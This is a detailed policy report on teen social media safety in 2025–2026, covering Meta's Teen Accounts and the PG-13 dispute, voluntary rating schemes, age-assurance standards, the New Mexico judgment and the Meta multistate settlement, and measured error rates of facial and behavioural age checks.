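### Instagram's Teen Accounts and the PG-13 label

Meta launched Teen Accounts, its own standard, on Instagram in 2024. They place teenagers in private accounts by default, restrict contact from adults whom Meta considers suspicious, and filter what teenagers see. The privacy default is easy to check, while outside tests of the other protections have since been disputed. The content filter is much harder to assess, because Meta described it by comparing it to something else.

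On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that the filter would be "guided by" the PG-13 film rating, which warns American parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film studios' trade body, owns that rating as a trademark. It objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. The letter called Meta's comparison "literally false and highly misleading", according to Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the association feared the label would erode trust in film ratings.

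The objection had merit as well as a commercial motive. A panel of parents watches each film before it gets a rating, whereas Instagram relies on software that sorts an enormous number of posts and will inevitably misclassify some. Naresh Kilaru, a lawyer for the association, argued in Finnegan's *How Instagram's 'PG-13' Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026) that parents who were unhappy with Meta's automated system would start to doubt the film ratings too.

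In December Meta changed the wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added a disclaimer. Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled the dispute on 31 March 2026, and Meta agreed to cut its references to PG-13 substantially from 15 April. The association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) that the agreement would help to ensure that parents "do not conflate the two systems". Meta's content policies stayed the same. A Meta spokesperson said in TheWrap's *Meta and MPA Reach Compromise to Limit PG-13 Rating References* that the company had reviewed them against film criteria and parents' feedback, and that this was "not changing".

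The one outside body that forced a correction did so to protect its trademark. The correction made the label more accurate, but parents still can't tell from it how often the filter fails. "Inspired by" is also a weaker commitment than "guided by", since a company can take inspiration from a standard without meeting any part of it.

Until August 2026, Meta could weaken Teen Accounts as long as it complied with the law on deception and existing statutes. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the Meta settlement now requires the company to keep its current content standards for teenagers and its private defaults in the participating states and territories, and most of the settlement's terms last ten years.

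### The Safe Online Standards ratings

The Mental Health Coalition, a nonprofit founded by the fashion designer Kenneth Cole, launched the most ambitious voluntary scheme of 2026, the Safe Online Standards, on 10 February. The scheme rates platforms on how they protect users aged 13 to 19, focusing particularly on suicide and self-harm content. The coalition's campaign material for policymakers refers to 24 benchmarks in five areas, covering platforms' policies, functions, governance and handling of content. Evaluators will consider how easily teenagers can take breaks from their feeds and how often they see inappropriate posts, according to Tubefilter's *Meta, TikTok, and Snap agree to be rated for teen safety* (2026).

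The Mental Health Coalition's launch release, *First-Ever Standards and Ratings To Protect Teen Mental Health Online* (2026), listed Discord, Google and YouTube, Meta, TikTok, Pinterest, Roblox and Twitch as the first participants. Snap agreed to go through the evaluation during 2026. X and Reddit were not on the list.

Companies submit documents about their policies, tools and features, an independent panel of experts evaluates them, and the coalition publishes a colour-coded rating. Publication gives the scheme an advantage over MySpace's examiner, who reported only to the attorneys general, but its method of measurement is weaker than that of the European tests. A panel can learn from a company's documents that a reporting tool exists and how it is supposed to work, but someone has to send complaints to discover that most go unanswered. The benchmark on how often teenagers see harmful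 posts has a similar weakness. Only the platform holds the full data, so the panel will have to trust the company's figures unless it collects its own evidence.

The launch release mentions no penalty for a poor rating and no minimum period of membership. The code relies instead on advertisers, who could use the ratings to decide where to spend their money. That might work, since advertising pays for most of these platforms, but only if large brands stop advertising on a badly rated platform even when it reaches the customers they want.

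The coalition says it developed the standards without money or influence from technology companies or governments. Engadget, in *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system*, noted that the coalition had previously worked extensively with Meta. The coalition also promotes the ratings to policymakers as an alternative to "blanket bans", which gives platforms a political reason to join as well as a safety one. The ratings may still be sound, but given this history and incentive, the panel's working papers and any low score it gives to a large participant are more informative than the list of members.

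### Other joint commitments in 2026

Apart from the ratings, the joint commitments of 2026 are either narrower or much broader than a teen safety code. In September, TikTok announced that it was working with Lantern, a programme through which companies share warning signs about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives*). Lantern can help a platform find an offender who has moved from another app, but it does not set default protections or time limits.

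A week later, AI and technology executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding", which leaves the signatories to decide what follows a breach. The accord concerned AI development in general, and the rules for teenagers who use chatbots still come mainly from each company. Meta has urged its rivals to adopt its settlement terms as an industry standard, but Hutchinson's *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms* (2026) reported that YouTube had declined. Spangler's *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap had not signed on by late November either.

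### Technical standards that a code can cite

Citing a technical standard can make a code more specific, as long as the code's author knows what the standard leaves undecided. Three such standards are relevant to teen safety.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, published in December 2025, provides a common framework for age assurance systems, which verify, estimate or infer a person's age. It describes the characteristics a buyer or regulator should look at: how the system functions and performs, how it protects privacy and security, and whether people can use it and complain about it. Performance includes how accurately the system classifies people and whether its errors affect different groups equally.

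ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) lets policymakers choose the age threshold, the type of system and method, and how effective the system must be. Certification to this framework therefore does not by itself show that a method would meet New York's error caps. Two further parts of the standard, on methods and on measuring performance, are still in development, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*.

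Unlike most ISO standards, the framework is free. The European Commission, a United Nations telecommunications agency and the age-check industry's trade body had petitioned for this, as Biometric Update reported in *International age assurance standard to be open, free of charge*. Companies have begun to obtain certificates, and Veratad, an American provider of age checks, was among the first, according to Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard*.

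IEEE 2089.1 is a separate standard on age verification, from the engineers' association IEEE. Tony Allen, whose Age Check Certification Scheme tests companies against it, told Biometric Update that it shares the ISO framework's principles but adds specific measures of success. The standard grades an age check on six indicators, including accuracy, fraud prevention and how often the service repeats the check. The four overall levels of confidence are asserted, standard, enhanced and strict. The lowest may rely on a user's own statement, according to IEEE's *What Are the Indicators of Confidence for Online Age Verification?*. A useful code would name the level, because if Clipwell promised only to "follow IEEE 2089.1", it could argue that its date-of-birth form was enough.

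IEEE 2089, from 2021, covers the design of the whole service. It grew out of the principles of the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights charity, and treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company must recognise that a user is a child, take account of children's capacities and rights, offer fair terms and present information in a way children can understand. It must also keep a record that links each risk it finds to a requirement for the product. If Clipwell's team identified late-night notifications as a risk, the record should show what they decided to do about it and whether engineers built it.

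A company can claim conformity with IEEE (2021) only if it achieves all the outcomes and completes all the required tasks in nine clauses of the standard. But the standard does not require the people who check the work to be independent of those who did it, or the company to consult an expert on children. It also regulates the design process rather than the result, so two companies could both follow it and still choose different notification settings.

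### Do the advantages of voluntary codes hold up?

Supporters of voluntary codes point first to speed. The European companies agreed in February 2009 to have safeguards in place by April, and Instagram made teenagers' accounts private more than two years before New York's feed restrictions were due to start. A company can change a default in its own software for millions of users in a day. But voluntary codes can also be slow to negotiate and carry out. MySpace's statement took nearly two years to negotiate, and two years after the European deadline, 12 of the 14 networks tested had not made minors' profiles private by default.

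The claim about technical detail is stronger. MySpace's engineers thought of stopping adults from befriending a 15-year-old whose last name they didn't know, which few legislators would have done. The company could also have changed the rule within days if adults had found a way round it. The ISO and IEEE standards have the same advantage, since a statute defining every kind of age check would soon be out of date. But parents can learn little about how well a measure works from details of its design, and none of MySpace's 63 measures came with a published failure rate.

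A voluntary code can also apply in several countries. Collier argued in 2009 that the European pact was much more workable than the American attorneys general's push for age verification, which would have bound only sites in one country. The pact covered services from Estonia to Spain when there was no EU law on platform design. But the companies that would lose the most from a restriction have the most reason not to sign.

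On this record, companies keep voluntary promises most reliably when doing so takes little effort or sacrifice. They added reporting buttons and rewrote their terms for children, but were slower to answer complaints or to give up the connections users make through public profiles. A promise that would reduce a platform's users or viewing time deserves little credit until someone outside the company has tested the live product. For Clipwell, a published test of its teenage accounts would be worth more than a third logo on its safety page.

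## What the social media lawsuits decided and how they were settled

A lawsuit can force a company to accept rules it would not agree to in a voluntary code. By the end of August 2026, US lawsuits had produced two detailed, public sets of rules for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram: a judge's order in New Mexico and the Meta settlement.

### How thousands of claims became a few trials

Families, school districts and state attorneys general have filed thousands of claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Most allege that the companies designed their apps to keep young people using them compulsively and hid the risks. Trying every claim separately would take decades and repeat the same arguments over the same documents.

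In multidistrict litigation, a panel of judges sends similar federal cases from around the country to one judge, who rules on the legal questions they share and supervises the exchange of evidence. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case. The federal social media cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. Many other plaintiffs sued in California's state courts, which used a similar procedure to group their cases in Los Angeles. New Mexico's case against Meta stayed outside both groups.

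A few representative cases then go to trial before the rest, in what are called bellwether trials. Their verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they show both sides how juries react to the evidence and what a claim may be worth. A company that lost the first three would probably offer the remaining plaintiffs more, while if it won all three, many plaintiffs would settle for little or give up.

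### How the design claims got past Section 230

The New Mexico Department of Justice says that, to get past Section 230, it sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher of other people's posts. The state court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, according to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026).

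In August 2026, the same court, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, explained its reasoning in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Section 230 protects a company only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information. The argument is usually about the second condition. A claim that Meta should have removed a dangerous video treats it as a publisher, but the plaintiffs argue that a claim that it should have built a reasonably safe app does not.

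The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, found no binding precedent and relied on three decisions from other jurisdictions. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over two Snapchat features that Snap had made itself, a Speed Filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling and a reward system that allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour. In 2025 Nevada's highest court let the state sue TikTok over features that allegedly kept young users on the app for as long as possible.

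The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video that another user had posted. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. That reasoning carries a risk for plaintiffs, because companies can claim First Amendment protection for their own speech.

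In the federal case, Gonzalez Rogers refused in June 2026 to dismiss the states' claims before trial. She found that the two sides disputed facts that a trial would have to settle, including whether Meta had deceived the public and what it knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta appealed, citing Section 230. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal and declined to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

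### The Los Angeles verdict and the private settlements

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury sided with a young woman who said she had suffered depression after becoming hooked on Facebook and Instagram. Her claim was negligence, meaning that Meta had failed to take reasonable care, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case*. Bracy notes in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that the jury also found Google, which owns YouTube, liable. A verdict of this kind compensates one person and does not order a company to change its product, though the prospect of many similar verdicts may persuade it to.

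Snap, TikTok and YouTube have also settled privately with some individual plaintiffs and with the first school district in line for trial. The parties to a private settlement can keep even the sum secret, as Snap and TikTok did when they settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff shortly before her trial. Someone writing a teen safety standard can learn very little from such an agreement because it gives no design terms to copy or results to check.

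### New Mexico's verdict and the judge's order

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the court divided the case into two parts. The first was a jury trial that ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. After deliberating for less than a day, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting the risks of its platforms.

The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

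In May, Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a condition that unreasonably harms the health, safety or welfare of a whole community. The usual example is pollution, and the judge repeatedly compared Meta to a factory. The remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which means reducing or ending the harm.

Meta replied that many other things damage teenagers' mental health in New Mexico, including poverty and violence, and that teenagers there use YouTube and TikTok more. Biedscheid accepted these facts but not Meta's conclusion, because under the rule he applied, a company is responsible if it contributed substantially to the harm, even if others did too. His findings rest partly on Meta's own documents. According to an internal presentation from 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with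 problematic use. According to another from 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers".

The ruling leaves the scientific dispute over social media and depression unresolved. Biedscheid wrote that he would have found a nuisance even without evidence that social media had caused the condition of a given share of young people. He based the finding partly on sleep loss, disruption in schools and sexual exploitation.

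On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's penalty. Of that, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge cut it to five years because a longer one would treat harms that did not yet exist. He reduced the sum again because other companies shared the blame.

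This result came from a state court in Santa Fe. The two amounts add up to $942 million, of which only the jury's $375 million is a penalty. Some reports misreported this, including Bracy, who described it as a $1 billion penalty from a federal court.

The order also regulates Facebook and Instagram directly for five years. Among other things, Meta must:

- stop adults from messaging under-18s they are not connected to, and never recommend a minor's account to such adults;
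- prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s;
- limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across the two platforms;
- send under-18s no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to;
- keep their accounts private and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to a change.

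### What the New Mexico judge would not order

The state had asked for far more, including age checks that were 99% accurate, according to AllMind AI's *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. The judge set no accuracy figure, although he called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents.

Biedscheid's main obstacle was COPPA, which he concluded barred him from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data or track them, even to find out how old they were. The FTC had said in early 2026 that it would not enforce COPPA against some data collection for age checks, but he gave this little weight because the agency could reverse its position. He also thought it unfair to impose difficult sign-up checks on one company when teenagers could move to another.

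He therefore adopted Meta's own proposals, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must keep improving its age prediction and try to develop a model for detecting under-13s within two years. When its systems predict that a user is under 13, it must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't provide it within 30 days. It must also set up a portal where schools can report accounts that may belong to children under 13. None of these duties has a maximum error rate, so the state could show that Meta had skipped a step but would struggle to show that its age checks were too inaccurate.

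Section 230 and the First Amendment limited the remedy against Meta, although they had not protected it from liability. The judge agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use. But because they also determine how people see other users' posts, he declined to restrict those features and said that legislatures or regulators should address them. He was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because they have less to do with the posts themselves.

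He also rejected the state's request for an outside monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must file a public report on its compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach. This arrangement relies on New Mexico's staff to find problems, although Meta holds most of the evidence.

### The Meta settlement

Twelve days after the New Mexico order, the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland. Their states were among the 29 in a federal lawsuit filed in October 2023. The suit accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms and of violating COPPA by collecting data from children under 13.

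The trial had lasted just over a week when the two sides announced a deal on 26 August. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify, and Mark Zuckerberg was expected to follow (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years (State attorneys general and Meta, *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day it was announced (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026).

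A judge can approve a consent judgment only after finding it fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, which is usual in such settlements.

The settlement limits teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram, blocks night-time use by default, and requires better age checks and an independent auditor. The courts that enter the consent judgments can enforce or modify these terms, but parents cannot sue under the settlement if their child's account lacks a required protection.

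### Who signed, and for how much

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. Many of them had not joined the federal lawsuit. Nine attorneys general had sued in their own states' courts, and the agreement halted a trial in Tennessee's lawsuit.

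New Mexico, Texas and Florida are missing from the list. New Mexico had its own judgment, and Texas made its own agreement. Florida is missing even though its attorney general had helped lead the investigation that produced the federal suit.

Some people, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, counted 52 attorneys general, probably because they included Texas. Most of the confusion about the money also comes from Texas. The 51 participants will receive up to $17.1 billion, and Texas separately announced more than $1 billion, for a total of roughly $18 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) likewise treats the Texas and multistate settlements as two agreements, which together require numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram.

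Meta may not have to pay the full amount of the main settlement. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion over ten years, while the other $5 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. News From The States puts the two parts at $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion, which add up to the $18 billion that Meta uses.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
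| $12.1 billion | Guaranteed payments to the 51 participants |
| $17.1 billion | The same, plus the payments that depend on rivals |
| About $18 billion | The 51 participants and Texas, including the payments that depend on rivals |

The guaranteed payments average $1.21 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible. California expects to receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. The state's announcement says the settlement earmarks a significant portion for preventing or treating harm to young Californians, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend it.

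### Which claims survive

The participating attorneys general gave up the state consumer protection and COPPA claims in their lawsuits. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*, they also released certain claims over the data Meta needs to detect children under 13, and Meta's promise to build a detection model depends on that release. The release solves part of the problem that stopped the New Mexico judge, but the FTC did not sign the settlement, so Meta still depends on the agency choosing not to act.

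The agreement leaves in place claims that individuals, schools, school districts and other government bodies bring independently. According to JURIST, it also states that it does not establish a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. The standard of care is the level of caution a reasonable company would use, and a plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant fell below it.

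Suppose a teenager in Florida sues Clipwell, the imaginary video app, for negligence. Her lawyer argues that any careful platform would limit teenagers to two hours a day, since Meta does. Clipwell can answer that Meta accepted the limit to end a lawsuit and that the settlement disclaims any wider standard. The Florida court would still decide for itself what reasonable care requires. Even without the settlement, it could hear from experts that time limits are practical and effective.

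### Did New Mexico win more?

Torrez welcomed the settlement as "real progress" but said it fell short of what his state had won. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), he named two gaps: a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and stronger protection against adults who target children in private messages. The Department of Justice in Wisconsin, one of the settling states, called the settlement's changes "more significant and comprehensive than previously ordered by any court", which would include the court in Santa Fe.

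| | New Mexico order | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised chatbot conversations with minors | Banned | No direct ban, according to Torrez |
| Messages from unconnected adults | Banned | Weaker safeguards, according to Torrez |
| Time limit | 90 hours a month, mandatory | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
| Personalised feeds | No change | Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed |
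| Outside checks | None; Meta reports on itself | Independent auditor |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |

Torrez is right about contact and chatbots, where New Mexico's rules are simple prohibitions. The settlement is stronger on most other points. Its limit of two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico allows, although parents can remove the limit. The auditor matters more, since someone outside Meta will have access to its systems and staff. Neither the settlement nor New Mexico's order switches off recommendation algorithms by default, an omission that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, complained about in the settlement.

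New Mexico's $942 million comes to roughly $450 per resident, compared with between $40 and $55 per resident for California's share. But California's first payment does not depend on an appeal.

### Appeals and cases still to come

Meta said it would appeal the March verdicts, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. It also said it would appeal the August order. Torrez told Source NM that the process could take "months, if not years". He planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

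Teenagers in New Mexico may also have to wait. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* pointed out that the order gives Meta no deadline for introducing the new protections. The five-year period also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. California's attorney general, by contrast, expects the settlement's changes within months.

Hundreds of lawsuits by individuals and school districts against Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google were still pending when the states settled, and Texas had a case against TikTok due for trial in autumn 2026. The appeals could affect all of these cases. If a higher court decided that Section 230 covers design features such as notifications, the New Mexico order could be overturned and many of the pending claims dismissed. The Meta settlement would be much harder to undo, because it is based on Meta's agreement rather than on a finding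 that Meta broke the law.

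## Telling who is a minor: methods and measured accuracy

Every protection in the Meta settlement and the New Mexico order depends on Meta knowing which accounts belong to minors. Clipwell has the same problem, and its date-of-birth form cannot solve it. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes three main types of age assurance. Verification checks documents or records, estimation relies on physical features such as a face, and inference uses existing information about the user.

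### How each method works

Self-declaration requires only a date of birth, which anyone can make up. It was still the only age check for new accounts on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026). A declared age can still be useful because few adults pretend to be 15, apart from those who want to contact children. Clipwell could therefore protect everyone who claims to be a teenager and concentrate its checks on people who claim to be adults.

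To verify age with a document, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software checks that the document looks genuine and reads the date of birth. The user may also have to take a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document so that a child can't use a parent's ID. Some providers read the passport's chip or consult bank or mobile phone records instead. Verification gives an exact age, but it reveals who the user is, and many young teenagers have no photo ID.

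Facial age estimation starts with a selfie or short video. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) explains that a trained model predicts the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, then reports to the platform whether the user is above the threshold. The provider should then delete the image. The software doesn't need to recognise the person, so someone without identity documents can use it.

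Age inference relies on what people do on the platform. Instagram looks at posts about birthdays or school, which posts people linger on, who their friends are and when they log in (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI to tell which users are*). Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school. Meta's software also looks for visual clues to age in photos that people post, while YouTube uses watch histories. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company needs a detailed record of their behaviour, and a new account has little history.

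An app store or operating system can also send each app the user's age range. This signal is only as reliable as the age check behind it, and Utah's law requires a stricter check than California's.

With a reusable credential, a provider checks a user's age once and issues a digital token that confirms, for example, that the user is over 18. The user can then show the token to other services without repeating the check. AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026) describes France's "double-blind" system for pornography sites, in which the company that verifies the user's age does not know which site requested the check, and the site learns only whether to let the user in. The Australian trial concluded that facial estimates are not currently suitable for creating verifiable credentials, because an estimate is a probability rather than a fixed fact.

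### Why users near the threshold are hardest to class

A 17-year-old passes as an adult if the software overestimates their age by one year, while a 14-year-old passes only if it overestimates by four. Suppose Clipwell uses facial estimation, and its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the user's true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so that about two-thirds are within 2.5 years of the truth. The table shows how many users of each age would pass as adults if Clipwell required them to look at least 18, and how many if it required them to look at least 21.

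| True age | Pass if the estimate is 18 or over | Pass if the estimate is 21 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 21% | 2% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% |
| 22 | 95% | 66% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% |

The higher pass mark is a buffer age. It prevents most of the errors among 17-year-olds, but 79% of 19-year-olds now fail. Clipwell would have to offer these adults a second check, such as showing a document. The Australian trial gives the example of a service for adults that accepts anyone who looks 21 or over, refuses anyone who looks under 15 and sends everyone in between to another method.

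The U18 false positive rate is the share of actual 13- to 17-year-olds whom a method wrongly classes as 18 or older. It depends on the users' ages as well as the software. With a pass mark of 18, Clipwell's rate would be 5% if all its teen users were 14 and 34% if they were all 17. A company that tests its method mainly on younger teenagers will therefore report a lower rate than it achieves on a platform whose teen users are mostly 17.

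### What NIST found about faces

The most thorough independent tests of facial age estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers cannot see. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used around 11 million images from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the same set of visa photos, the average error of the most accurate software fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

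NIST also measures how often minors pass a "Challenge-25" check, which accepts only people who look at least 25. The next table gives results from the August 2025 update for three of the 33 algorithms, using immigration office photos. Regula's was among the best and Hangzhuo AIlu's was the worst. The third was the newest entry at the time from Yoti, which supplies age checks to technology companies.

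| True age | Regula | Yoti | Hangzhuo AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |

The choice of supplier matters. Regula's and Yoti's results would both be within New York's error limits for ages 14 to 17, but only because of the seven-year buffer. The buffer would inconvenience many young adults, since only 12% of 20-year-olds passed with Regula's software and 24% with Yoti's, and the rest would need a second check.

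Accuracy also varies widely between groups. Most of the algorithms passed girls as adults more often than boys. Yoti's passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys the same age. NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and does not try to measure skin tone from photographs. One algorithm, from the Slovak company Innovatrics, passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but only 1.4% of those born in East Asia, and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported a similar pattern in average error across people aged 14 to 30, from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

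These differences affect safety as well as fairness. If the software classifies a 15-year-old girl as an adult, she loses her private account and the limits on who can message her. If a rule caps only the overall error rate, a company could comply while misclassifying a much larger share of one group.

Newer software is narrowing the gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In NIST's report of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate, at 1.7%. But there is still no single best product, because the rankings change with the ages and groups tested, the image resolution and the threshold (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the*). Clipwell should ask a supplier for its results on teenagers at the threshold Clipwell plans to use, because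 a high overall ranking may depend on accuracy with 40-year-olds.

The NIST figures may also overstate the products' accuracy. Most algorithms do worse on poor photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's newest entry was 2.4 years on arrest photos but 4.3 years on border webcam images. The error could be larger still for a selfie taken in a dark bedroom. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or cosmetics, so their results provide little evidence about teenagers who are trying to look older.

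### Australia's trial

Australia tested age-checking products on teenagers before its ban on under-16s took effect. The trial, published in August 2025, examined more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers. The facial tests used school pupils and "mystery shoppers", who tried the systems as ordinary users would. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

The results were much worse near the age thresholds that matter for social media. The table shows the share of each age group that passed separate checks, without a buffer, for being at least 13 and at least 16.

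| True age | Passed the 13+ check | Passed the 16+ check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 47% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

The 16+ check passed nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and rejected one in seven 16-year-olds. The 13+ check let in most 12-year-olds and 45% of ten-year-olds. That is far more than the bell curve in the Clipwell example would predict, which suggests that the systems tended to overestimate young children's ages. Actual error rates may be higher, since the 16+ figures leave out two suppliers that performed consistently badly.

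The trial's written conclusions do not always match these numbers. The report states that a 13+ check reliably rejects 11- and 12-year-olds, although about half of the 11-year-olds passed it. It also gives the rejection rate for 16-year-olds as 8.5% in one place and 13.9% in another. The detailed results are therefore a better source than the summary for anyone citing the trial in a standard.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group that opposes the age rules, objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed, and that some members resigned in protest. The trial was also run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a company whose business is certifying age checks. These are good reasons to be wary of the government's conclusion that age assurance is "practical and achievable", but weaker reasons to doubt the detailed results, since an organisation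 that wanted to promote facial estimation would be unlikely to invent a 73% failure rate for 15-year-olds.

Like NIST, the trial found that error rates differed between demographic groups. Some systems were less accurate for non-white users and for women and girls near the thresholds, and Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in suppliers' training data.

### Much less evidence on behaviour

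There is much less independent evidence on inferring age from behaviour, even though Meta and YouTube rely on this method and OpenAI uses a version for ChatGPT. NIST's programme tests only age estimation from faces. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E*, from the Australian trial, assessed inference, but much of that work concerned facts from records rather than the private models that social platforms use. The trial team also confused the methods at one point, and a correction to Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* explains that Snap's system uses behavioural information, not biometric information as the report had stated.

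Outside researchers can collect faces and birth dates, but only Meta can run its model on years of Instagram activity. The company has said that adding visual clues from photos can "significantly increase" the number of underage accounts it finds and removes, but this doesn't show how many it misses. Measuring the error rate would require having an outsider confirm the ages of a sample of users, then comparing those ages with Meta's classifications.

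Inferring age from a user's activity may well be more accurate than a single face scan, since a teenager can look 20 in a selfie and still spend the evening messaging classmates. But the model could classify a 19-year-old who coaches a school team and follows its players as a 16-year-old. Without published error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how often either happens.

### What happened in practice

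Australia's experience suggests that the timing of an age check matters as much as its accuracy. Testers who had helped design the country's system opened 50 accounts and declared an age of 16, the legal minimum. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. Some platforms may have planned to check ages later from users' behaviour, but by then a 14-year-old would already have an account.

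AFP attributed the Australian ban's limited effect to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. VPNs probably explain only part of it, because a child doesn't need to hide their location from a platform that accepts whatever age they type.

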